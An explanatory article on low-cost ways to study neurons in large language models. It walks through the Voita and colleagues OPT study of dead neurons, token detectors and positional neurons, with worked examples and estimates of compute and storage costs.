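# Low-cost methods for studying neurons in large language models, compared with circuit tracing

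## What is a neuron in a language model, and how can it be studied?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of this work concerns neurons, which are individual numbers inside certain layers of the model. A small model has tens of thousands of neurons and a large one has millions. Researchers can study them by running text through a model and recording which neurons are active where, which takes few resources. Tracing circuits takes more, and aims to show which parts of a model combine to produce a particular output. Both approaches depend on how a language model processes text, and in particular on what a neuron receives and passes on.

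### From text to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings of characters such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at each position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 blocks of layers.

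Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each block of a transformer has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "bat" can include information from "baseball" earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer or FFN, then processes each position separately. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

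Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which every layer reads from and writes to. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the second layer can pass information directly to the twentieth. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the sum with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

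### What a neuron reads and writes

Leaving out bias terms and the rescaling that most models apply before each layer, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Neuron $i$ has two sets of weights. Its input weights $k_i$ determine what it reads: the layer multiplies them with the residual stream, number by number, and adds up the products. The function $f$ turns that total into the neuron's activation. The output weights $v_i$ determine what the neuron writes, and the activation determines how much of it. In GPT-2's smallest version each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, which makes about 37,000 in the whole model.

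The simplest common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, in a residual stream of only three numbers, a neuron might have input weights (1, 1, 0) and output weights (0, 0, 0.5). If the residual stream is (2, −1, 0), the total and the activation are both 1, so the neuron adds (0, 0, 0.5). If it is (−2, 1, 0), the total is −1, ReLU makes the activation 0, and the neuron adds nothing.

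In ReLU models, "active" has an exact meaning: the neuron's output is above zero. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used this definition in *Neurons in Large Language Models* to study Meta's OPT models. Most newer models use smoother functions or gated layers, where a neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose what counts as "active".

### Why single neurons and not any direction

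The activations of one layer also form a vector, and a researcher could study any direction in its space, such as the first neuron plus half of the second. There is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful than such mixtures, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately.

The architecture does not favour any particular set of axes in the residual stream. If someone applied one fixed rotation to every residual vector and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model's outputs would stay the same, although every coordinate would hold a different mixture of the old ones. This does not work inside an MLP layer, where the result depends on the axes, which are the neurons. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1,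 −1) again. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors call this a privileged basis, and argue that it encourages the features a model represents (properties of the input, such as the text being in French) to line up with single neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they searched among neuron activations than among the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, and they suspect the neurons' privileged basis is the reason. The contrast with the residual stream is weaker in real models than in theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that the residual stream's coordinates also carry special significance in practice. They tentatively attribute this to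 Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it normalises each dimension separately.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but a layer may represent more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the pigeonhole principle then rules out a separate neuron for each feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement, called superposition, in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their simplest case stores two features in a single number, A as +1 and B as −1. The network recovers A when the number is positive and B when it is negative. When both are present, they cancel to 0 and the network recovers neither. If A and B each occur independently at one position in 100, they coincide at only one in 10,000. Rarer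 features coincide even less often, so storing them together causes fewer errors.

A ReLU neuron cannot hold −1, so sharing in an MLP layer has to take another form. The same researchers trained networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron had one feature to itself. With somewhat rarer features, the three most important kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two in a kind of binary code. With weights of plus and minus one, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, neuron 1 computes ReLU(A − B + C) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(−A + B + C):

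| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Features A and C both activate neuron 1, so someone who records only that neuron will see it active in two unrelated situations and cannot tell them apart without looking at neuron 2. When A and B occur together, neither neuron is active.

Neuron 1 is polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. Making the features even rarer in the toy networks left no neuron with only one feature. The toy-model researchers say it is very unclear what generalises to real models, but they also write that neurons with one clean feature seem rare in large language models. The 2021 framework paper had similarly reported difficulty forming hypotheses about most MLP neurons. The exceptions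 were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

### Three questions about a neuron

Asking what a neuron does can mean asking when it is active, what it adds to the residual stream, or how altering it changes the model's output. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) separates a neuron's activity from what it writes. A neuron's direct contribution to a token's score is its activation multiplied by the match between its output weights and that token's output vector. Only the activation varies with the text, because the match is fixed once training ends. The paper examines a GPT-2 neuron whose output weights favour "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and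 "soda". When its activation is zero, the neuron adds nothing to the scores of those tokens.

Both numbers together are still not enough to predict what would happen without the neuron. They nearly are for a neuron in the last MLP layer, because only the final conversion to logits follows. Many later layers use, transform and sometimes erase what an earlier neuron adds to the residual stream, and its direct push towards a token may also be a small part of its contribution. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models of 125 million parameters and measured the angle between each MLP layer's output, converted into token scores, and the model's final logits. The angle stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model, where 90 would mean no alignment, and fell to about 55 only over the last four layers. These are small models and whole-layer outputs, not single neurons, but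 the results are a reason for caution when inferring an early neuron's purpose from the tokens it appears to promote.

To learn how a neuron affects a model's output, researchers have to change the neuron's activation. They can set it to zero or to its average value, which is called ablation, or they can increase it. Geva, Caciularu and their co-authors increased the weight of only ten neurons' outputs in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its generated text by almost 50%.

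The main methods differ in what they reveal about a neuron. Activation statistics, such as the share of token positions at which a neuron is active, describe when it is active. Weight analysis shows what the neuron writes, without running the model on any text, and analysis of the input weights also gives hints about when the neuron will be active. Circuit tracing estimates how much each unit contributes to the output on particular prompts, and these estimates are then checked with interventions such as ablation.

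### MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as a value. The paper proposes that the key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the value holds a distribution over the tokens likely to follow that pattern. In the paper's illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value puts most of the probability on "while".

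They tested the two halves on a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles. For the keys, they sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, found the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in layers 10 to 16 were more often about a topic, such as television shows. This is decent evidence that strong activations follow recognisable patterns, but it doesn't show what the same neurons do at the many positions where they are only weakly active.

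The evidence on values, the neurons' output weights, is weaker. For each neuron, the researchers took the passage that activated it most and checked whether the next token in that passage was the one the neuron's output weights favoured most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the lower layers may not work in the same space as the output vectors, which would be consistent with Oskin's angles. A single neuron also does not usually determine a layer's prediction. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

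The 2022 paper made a looser claim, that values in every layer promote concepts rather than particular next tokens. Annotators looked at the 30 tokens that each sampled neuron's output weights favoured most, and could assign 55% of these tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors the figures were 23% and 16%, so people find some concepts in noise, but clearly fewer. The paper also argued that MLP layers build predictions mainly by raising the scores of candidate tokens, and much less by lowering the scores of competing ones.

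Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied the account to newer models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The two scored similarly on standard interpretability benchmarks. On one benchmark, which measures how well a few units can predict a property such as sentiment, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.83 and the autoencoder scored 0.85. An untrained model with random weights scored 0.80. Because the trained and untrained models scored so similarly, this benchmark gives little support to the claim that keys store patterns and values store predictions.

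Findings about particular neurons are a stronger challenge to the key-value account. It implies that a neuron's activity should depend on what the text contains, and that its output should promote likely next tokens. Voita and colleagues describe neurons in the OPT models that suppress the tokens that activate them. Those neurons also promote plausible next tokens, so they complicate the account without contradicting it. Other neurons in the same models respond to a token's position regardless of what the text says, which the account does not explain.

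## How does a study of binary activation patterns work, and what does it cost?

Voita and colleagues found the position-dependent neurons, and most of the others they describe, by recording only whether each neuron was active at each token position, not how strongly. The largest model they studied has 66 billion parameters, yet each of their main experiments ran on a single GPU.

### Running text through the models

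The OPT models suit this kind of study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, mostly English. The shared corpus makes differences between a small and a large model less likely to come from the training data. All the models use ReLU, which makes "active" unambiguous, and anyone can download those with up to 66 billion parameters.

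Voita and colleagues mostly used text held back from training, which came to over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems, Hacker News and Reddit posts, and computer code. To look for dead neurons, they used over 20 million tokens, adding more Wikipedia, mathematics and code as well as European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange questions. They wanted more text because a neuron that responds only to something rare will look dead in a small sample. Even 20 million tokens is only one for every 9,000 in the training corpus.

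The models only perform forward passes, computing their activations for a text as they would when predicting the next token. No training takes place, so the weights stay fixed, and once a layer has passed on its output, the GPU can discard everything else that layer computed.

The researchers could run a model too large for the GPU by keeping it in the computer's ordinary memory and loading one layer at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 66-billion-parameter model take up about 132 gigabytes, while the A100 GPUs that trained the largest OPT model hold 80 gigabytes each. A single layer needs only about 2 gigabytes. The GPU runs the first layer on a batch of texts, and a program records which neurons are above zero. The second layer's weights then replace those of the first, and the residual stream from the first layer becomes the input for the second. For some analyses,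 the researchers ran only the early layers.

### Activation frequency

A neuron's activation frequency is the fraction of examined positions at which it is active. A neuron active at 20,000 positions out of 20 million has a frequency of 0.1%. Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if it is active at none of the positions, although other text might still activate it. They leave dead neurons out when they average the frequency over a layer, because including many of them would make the average low even if the layer's other neurons were often active.

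### From n-grams to token detectors

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* adjacent tokens. When a neuron is active at some position, the researchers count the n-gram ending there as its trigger. When *n* is 1, they attribute every activation to the current token, even if something earlier in the text caused it.

For each neuron in the first half of each model that is not dead, they work out how many different n-grams it takes to cover at least 95% of the neuron's activations. One way is to rank the n-grams by how many activations each accounts for and go down the list until the total reaches 95%. For example, if a neuron is active 1,000 times, with 700 on "he", 260 on "him" and 40 on other tokens, its number is two, because "he" and "him" cover 96% of its activations. A neuron that is active throughout any passage about football would have a much higher number, because such passages contain many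 different tokens.

A low number does not make a neuron a token detector. A neuron that is active on "States" only when the previous token is "United" has a number of one, but it stays inactive whenever "States" appears in another phrase. The definition of a token detector therefore has two 95% conditions, which apply to neurons with a number between one and five:

- A token belongs to the neuron's group if the neuron is active at least 95% of the times that token occurs.
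- The tokens in the group must together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

Here is an invented neuron that is active 1,000 times:

| Token | Times it occurs | Times the neuron is active | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| "River" | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| "lake" | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All others | about 5 million | 11 | almost 0% |

Three tokens cover at least 95% of the activations, so the neuron is a candidate. Only "river" and "River" belong to its group, and they account for 939 of the 1,000 activations, or 93.9%, so the neuron narrowly fails. If it were active on "lake" 30 times instead of 50, the share would be 939 out of 980, or 95.8%, and it would pass. The number of token detectors found in a model depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold, and they report results for only one setting.

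The method is also less reliable for rare tokens, because the published rules set no minimum number of occurrences. A token that occurs once and happens to activate the neuron scores 100%. A token that occurs fewer than 20 times is excluded from the neuron's group if the neuron is inactive for even one occurrence, since 18 out of 19 is below 95%. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each appears about 100 times on average in 5 million tokens of text, but many appear far less often.

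The researchers also exclude the start-of-text marker that OPT models receive, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. A neuron counted as a detector of "river" may therefore also activate at the start of every text.

Voita and colleagues apply the same two 95% conditions to three-token sequences, but allow up to 50 sequences per neuron instead of five. They also compare each token detector's output weights with the tokens' output vectors, a step called vocabulary projection, to see which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses.

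### Measuring dependence on position

While counting dead neurons, the researchers noticed some that were active only at the first few positions of a text. To search for position-dependent neurons systematically, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron is active:

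$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

$T$ is the length of the texts, $r_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, and $r$ is its activation frequency over all positions. If $r_p$ is 0 or 1, one of the two terms counts as zero. The researchers used only full-length texts of 2,048 tokens so that every position occurs equally often. The texts came from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. They call a neuron positional if it scores above 0.05.

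If a neuron is active equally often at every position, $r_p$ always equals $r$, so both logarithms and the score are zero. A neuron that is active at all of the first 1,024 positions and at none of the others has an overall frequency $r$ of 0.5. At each position in the first half, the first term is log (1/0.5), or log 2, and the second is zero. In the second half, the first term is zero and the second is log 2. Every position contributes log 2, so the average is also log 2 (0.693 in natural logarithms), which is the highest possible score.

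A neuron that is active only at the first 20 positions depends just as completely on position, but it scores far less. Its frequency is 20/2,048, or about 0.0098. Each of the 20 active positions contributes log (1/0.0098), about 4.63, and each of the other 2,028 contributes only about 0.0098:

$$I \approx \frac{20 \times 4.63 + 2{,}028 \times 0.0098}{2{,}048} \approx 0.055$$

This is just enough to pass. For a neuron active only at the first 10 positions, the same calculation gives about 0.031, so the search misses it. Such a neuron must be active at at least the first 18 positions to pass if the paper uses natural logarithms, or the first 12 if it uses base 2, but the paper does not say which. With either base, the threshold probably excludes some of the neurons that prompted the search, because they are active so rarely that knowing the position can remove little uncertainty about whether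 they are active.

The threshold also excludes moderate preferences. A neuron that is active 30% of the time in the first half of a text and 10% in the second scores about 0.032 (using natural logarithms) and fails, although it is active three times as often in the first half. At 40% and 10%, it scores about 0.063 and passes. False positives from chance are much less of a problem, because with 1,000 texts, a neuron whose activity is unrelated to position would score only about 0.0005 on average.

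A high score does not show how a neuron's activation depends on position. For example, a neuron active at every second position would also score log 2. The researchers therefore plot activation frequency against position for the neurons they find. They sort these neurons by whether they switch on and off repeatedly along the text, and by whether the frequency reaches 0, 1, both or neither over some range of positions.

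A neuron can also seem to respond to position when it is responding to content that often appears there. For example, many code files begin with a list of the libraries they use, so a neuron that responds to such lists might seem to respond to early positions. Comparing code with encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems helps distinguish the two explanations, because those texts do not begin with such lists. If the pattern is the same in all three kinds of text, position is the more likely explanation.

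### How much there is to store

Voita and colleagues do not report how much storage or time they needed, but the models' dimensions allow an estimate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 66-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and a residual stream of 9,216 numbers. Hugging Face's *opt-66b / config.json*, the configuration file published with the model, lists 36,864 neurons for each MLP layer, four times the width of the residual stream. Each layer has as many neurons as the entire smallest OPT model, and the 64 layers together have 2,359,296.

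Storing one bit for every neuron at every one of 20 million positions would take 2,359,296 × 20,000,000 bits, or about 5.9 terabytes. Most of the statistics do not require this, because a program can update running counts during the forward pass and throw the bits away. The sizes below assume four bytes per count:

| What the researchers keep | Size for the whole model |
|---|---|
| Every activation as a two-byte number, for 20 million tokens | 94 terabytes |
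| Every on/off bit, for 20 million tokens | 5.9 terabytes |
| One count per neuron for each token in the vocabulary | 474 gigabytes |
| One count per neuron for each of 2,048 positions | 19 gigabytes |
| One count per neuron | 9.4 megabytes |

The smallest of these records is enough to find dead neurons and compute activation frequencies. The counts per position are enough to compute mutual information. Checking both 95% conditions takes the counts per vocabulary token and a list of how often each token occurs. The table of token counts is large, but researchers can build it one layer at a time, which takes about 7.4 gigabytes per layer.

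Sequences of three tokens are harder to tabulate, because 5 million tokens of text can contain millions of different sequences, and a full table would be larger than the bits it summarises. It is easier to store the bits for one layer, which take up about 23 gigabytes for this much text, compute the statistics, and then delete the bits.

### How long it takes

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). For 66 billion parameters and 20 million tokens, that makes about 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. This leaves out some of the work in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates this extra work, in operations per token, as twice the product of the number of layers,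 the text length and the width of the residual stream. Here it adds less than 2% to the total.

When Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model, each A100 GPU performed up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the forward passes would take about five hours on one GPU. The study would probably take longer, because a single GPU that keeps swapping layers may not reach that speed, and the estimate leaves out the time for counting. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, so training the same model once on the full corpus of 180 billion tokens would take 27,000 times as many operations as these forward passes.

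Moving the layers to the GPU can take longer than the computation. Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026), in *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*, timed the transfers on a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 GPU. One layer of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model took 47 milliseconds to move from pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly, and 130 milliseconds from ordinary memory. Moving all 64 layers would therefore take about 3 seconds from pinned memory and 8 seconds from ordinary memory.

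The total depends on how many texts the GPU processes each time it loads a layer. With one text of 2,048 tokens at a time, 20 million tokens require almost 9,800 passes through the model, and the transfers alone take about 8 hours from pinned memory or 23 from ordinary memory. With 16 texts at a time, the transfers take about half an hour from pinned memory or an hour and a half from ordinary memory. *DeepSpeed Inference* (2022) describes a system that streams layers to the GPU in the same way and uses large batches so that computing each layer takes longer than fetching its weights.

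In the extreme case, researchers could run all 20 million tokens through one layer before loading the next. They would then load each layer only once, but they would have to store about 369 gigabytes between layers to keep the residual stream for every token.

Adding the five hours of computation brings the total for the largest model to between five and a half hours and a little over a day. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are based on the computing speed of one GPU and the transfer speed of another, and on the assumption that the computer does not calculate and transfer at the same time.

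The same hardware would be far slower at writing text. A model generates one token at a time, so if the GPU had to load every layer again for each token, generating 20 million tokens would take almost two years, even from pinned memory. Sugiura and colleagues found that transfers took up about 98% of the time when a 30-billion-parameter OPT model generated text in a single conversation, even with some of its layers permanently on the GPU. A study of activations avoids this problem because the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a text together.

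### What the record leaves out

Activations of 0.01 and 10 both count as active, but the second adds a thousand times as much to the residual stream. Two neurons that are active equally often can therefore add very different amounts. A neuron may also be weakly active on many tokens and strongly active on only one, and the binary pattern doesn't show which one.

Counts for single neurons also don't show which neurons are active together. Two neurons that are each active at 10% of positions might always be active together or never. Joint activity matters when neurons share features, as in superposition. The full set of on/off bits would preserve this information. A table with one count for every pair of neurons would take about 11 terabytes, almost twice as much as the bits, so researchers who want to study pairs would have to choose a subset of neurons first.

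Activation frequencies also lose the order of events. A frequency of 10% could come from a neuron that is active at every tenth token or from one that stays active throughout one paragraph and then stops. Counting by position shows where in a text a neuron is active on average, and counting by n-gram preserves up to three tokens of context, but neither records how the neuron's activity develops over a particular text. Even the full set of bits would not show how activity in one layer leads to activity in the next. If a neuron in layer 3 and another in layer 10 are both active on "river", the first may have helped activate the second, or both may have responded separately to the same token.

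## What did binary patterns show in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters?

In 2023, Voita and colleagues applied these counts to OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The larger models had more dead neurons and more token detectors, but fewer neurons that marked exact positions. All the models belong to one family, so the trends may not hold in other families.

Larger OPT models have both more layers and wider ones. The totals below follow from the dimensions that Zhang and colleagues published, with four neurons in each MLP layer for every number in the residual stream:

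| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125m | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 350m | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1.3b | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.7b | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.7b | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| 13b | 40 | 20,480 | 819,200 |
| 30b | 48 | 28,672 | 1,376,256 |
| 66b | 64 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |

Voita and colleagues give exact counts mainly for the 66b model and mostly describe trends for the others. The 350m model doesn't follow several of these trends.

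### Dead neurons in the first half

In some layers of the 66b model, more than 70% of the neurons (at least 25,800 per layer) stayed inactive at all 20 million token positions. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that this model's MLP layers have 43.4 billion parameters, or about 680 million per layer. In a layer where 70% of the neurons never activated, about 475 million parameters had no effect on the model's output on this text.

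Only the first half of the network had a substantial share of dead neurons, and practically every neuron in the second half was active at least once. The live neurons were also active less often in larger models, and least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, measured OPT models to find out how much computation a GPU could skip. They also found the early layers much sparser than the later ones, with under 1% of neurons active per token in the early layers of the 66b model. But when they combined 10,000 samples of Wikipedia text, they found that the activations in the initial layers "approach dense" and concluded, without giving a percentage, that these neurons are not dead.

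This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 result, because the 20 million tokens included Wikipedia articles and should have activated at least as many neurons as a smaller sample of similar text. The two studies may have looked at different layers, since the 70% figure applies to some early layers and not necessarily to the very first ones. A new layer-by-layer count would take little compute and would probably resolve the discrepancy. There is good evidence that rarely active neurons are concentrated in the early layers, but weaker evidence for the exact share that is dead.

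### Why early layers might have so many

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent few concepts relative to their number of neurons. These layers deal largely with shallow patterns, such as particular words. In a large model, many of these patterns can each have their own neuron, with neurons left over. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so the neurons must be shared and all are in use. If this explanation is right, wider models should have more dead neurons, as the larger OPT models do.

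The dead neurons can't confirm this explanation, because it fits whether they never activate or activate only on patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Voita and colleagues argue that if some do respond only to such rare patterns, this would support the idea of dedicated neurons even more.

A later experiment counts against the simplest version of it. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons in each layer. By the end of training, a batch of 8,192 tokens activated 13.3% of the neurons in the first layer and 95.6% in the last. The first training batch had activated 97% of the first layer's neurons, so most of the unused ones became inactive during training.

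Wild and Anderson then tested whether the layers had more neurons than they needed. In one run, the first layer used 7,455 neurons, or 22.7%. They trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as it had used before. If the first layer had needed 7,455 neurons to represent a fixed number of concepts, it should now have used nearly all of them. Instead, it used 1,364, or 18.2%, so the share of unused neurons hardly changed, and the model performed substantially worse. These are small models, though, and a batch of 8,192 tokens will miss many neurons that 20 million tokens would activate.

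The first layer of this small model also differs from the early layers of OPT. Among neurons active at least once in a passage, the median first-layer neuron was active at 13.5% of the tokens, compared with 0.5% to 1.7% in the other layers. A neuron that responded only to one uncommon word would be active far less often, so most of a layer's neurons can be inactive without the rest each responding to a single word.

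The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, also affects how many neurons a model uses. When Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate to a third of its usual value, the first layer used 37.4% of its neurons instead of 13.3%. Zhang and colleagues trained the larger OPT models with lower learning rates than the smaller ones. If lower rates have the same effect in OPT, they should have left the larger models with fewer dead neurons, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain why those models have more.

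Researchers can also produce dead neurons on purpose. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero. At the recommended strength, over 30% of the neurons were inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties raised the share further. Changing the training penalty can therefore change the number of dead neurons even when the text, and presumably the concepts in it, stay the same.

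### Neurons that detect single tokens

Many of the live neurons in the first half of the largest models had 95% of their activations on just one to five tokens. The 66b model had 5,351 neurons that also met the stricter conditions for a token detector, and larger models generally had more of these detectors. Most detectors responded to several spellings or forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

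These 5,351 token detectors are about 0.45% of the 1.18 million neurons in the first half of the model. Even if 70% of those neurons were dead, the detectors would be only about 1.5% of the live ones. Voita and colleagues describe the early layers as representing many discrete features. The detectors are the clearest evidence for this, but most live neurons in these layers do something else or respond to tokens less cleanly.

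In the smaller models, the number of token detectors per layer rises over the first layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion or more parameters already have many in the first layer, and the number then changes in three stages. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models perform more complicated reasoning with more distinct stages. The number of detectors per layer is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't measure how the model uses them.

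The results for three-token sequences support the same conclusion. Larger models have more neurons dedicated to particular sequences, and the number of sequences with such a neuron jumps at 30 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models can represent additional kinds of features.

### Do the layers divide the vocabulary between them?

No layer of the 66b model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered more than 10,000, or about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary. Each layer mostly detected tokens that no earlier layer had detectors for.

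From this, Voita and colleagues infer that the layers behave like an ensemble, a group of models that each handle part of a task. One layer can handle "weather" and another "school", so together they cover far more words than a single layer could. In a strict sequence, each layer would instead build on the result of the one before. Voita and colleagues also cite earlier experiments as evidence, in which removing or reordering a transformer's layers made little difference to its performance.

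The small overlap shows that the layers don't simply detect the same tokens. It is weaker evidence that they divide the tokens in an organised way, because independent layers could produce a similar result. Suppose earlier layers have covered 10,000 tokens and the next layer detects 1,500. If those 1,500 are drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, about 80% of them will be new. If they are drawn at random from only 15,000 tokens suitable for detectors, about a third will be new. Voita and colleagues don't compare the overlap with what chance would produce, so it is unclear how far the layers divide the tokens in an organised way.

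The same problem is greater for three-token sequences. Each layer also covers mostly new sequences, but there are so many possible sequences that two layers would overlap little if the sets they covered were independent.

### Detectors that suppress their own tokens

One detector in layer 5 of the 66b model responds to "weather", with or without a capital letter or a space before it. These are some of the highest and lowest values that Voita and colleagues found for it by vocabulary projection:

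| Token | Match with the neuron's output weights |
|---|---|
| " patterns" | 0.11 |
| " conditions" | 0.10 |
| " weather" | −0.07 |
| " Weather" | −0.07 |

The neuron promotes words that often follow "weather", as expected from the key-value account, but it also lowers the score of "weather" itself. If we ignore the final rescaling and the effects of later layers, an activation of 1 would raise the score of " patterns" by 0.11 and lower that of " weather" by 0.07. This 0.18 change in the gap between their scores would multiply the probability of " patterns" relative to " weather" by about 1.2. An activation of 10 would multiply it by about 6. The binary pattern does not show which activation is closer to the one in the model.

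A model has a plausible reason to do this. When it reads "weather", the residual stream starts with a vector for that token, but by the last layer it has to contain a prediction of the next one. Earlier work had mostly looked at the tokens that neurons promote, which fits a view in which other information gradually buries the current token. Voita and colleagues argue that the model also removes it explicitly. To their knowledge, this was the first example of a mechanism that specialises in removing information from the residual stream.

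More than 80% of the token detectors had output weights that pointed away from the tokens they detect. A random vector would do so about half the time, so this is unlikely to be chance. The tokens a neuron detects are not always the ones it suppresses most. The "weather" neuron suppresses two unrelated word fragments, "bart" and "antry", slightly more than the tokens it detects. Another neuron responds to forms of "he", "him" and "himself", but the four tokens it suppresses most are all spellings of "his", which does not activate it.

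The study shows the direction in which these neurons write. It didn't test whether they actually remove the information, for example by switching off the "weather" neuron and checking whether later layers then contain more information about the word. The interpretation also relies on a token's output vector being similar to the vector that represents the same token at the start of the residual stream. If the two were very different, a neuron could make "weather" less likely as the next word without removing the information that it is the current word.

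### Neurons that track position

Voita and colleagues found four types of positional neuron:

- Oscillating neurons switch on and off repeatedly. In the clearest cases, they are active in exactly the same ranges of positions whether the text is an encyclopedia article, a mathematics problem or computer code.
- Some neurons are always active in one range and never in another, without oscillating. Most of these switch once, for example from active to inactive, at a certain position.
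- Some reach only one extreme. Such a neuron might never be active early in a text and then depend on the content later on.
- The rest depend strongly on position but have no range in which they are always or never active.

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten clear oscillating neurons. Their patterns are similar, but each is shifted along the text by a different amount. Together they cover all the positions, and none is redundant.

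Shifted patterns can locate a token much more precisely than one neuron could. In a simplified example, neuron A is active at positions 1–200 and 401–600, and neuron B has the same pattern shifted by 100 positions. Together they narrow the position down as follows:

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Possible positions up to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 1–100 or 401–500 |
| Active | Active | 101–200 or 501–600 |
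| Inactive | Active | 201–300 or 601–700 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 301–400 or 701–800 |

A third neuron that is active only up to position 400 would show which of the two ranges is correct. The smaller OPT models have many neurons of both kinds, so Voita and colleagues conclude that these models can determine a token's position fairly accurately.

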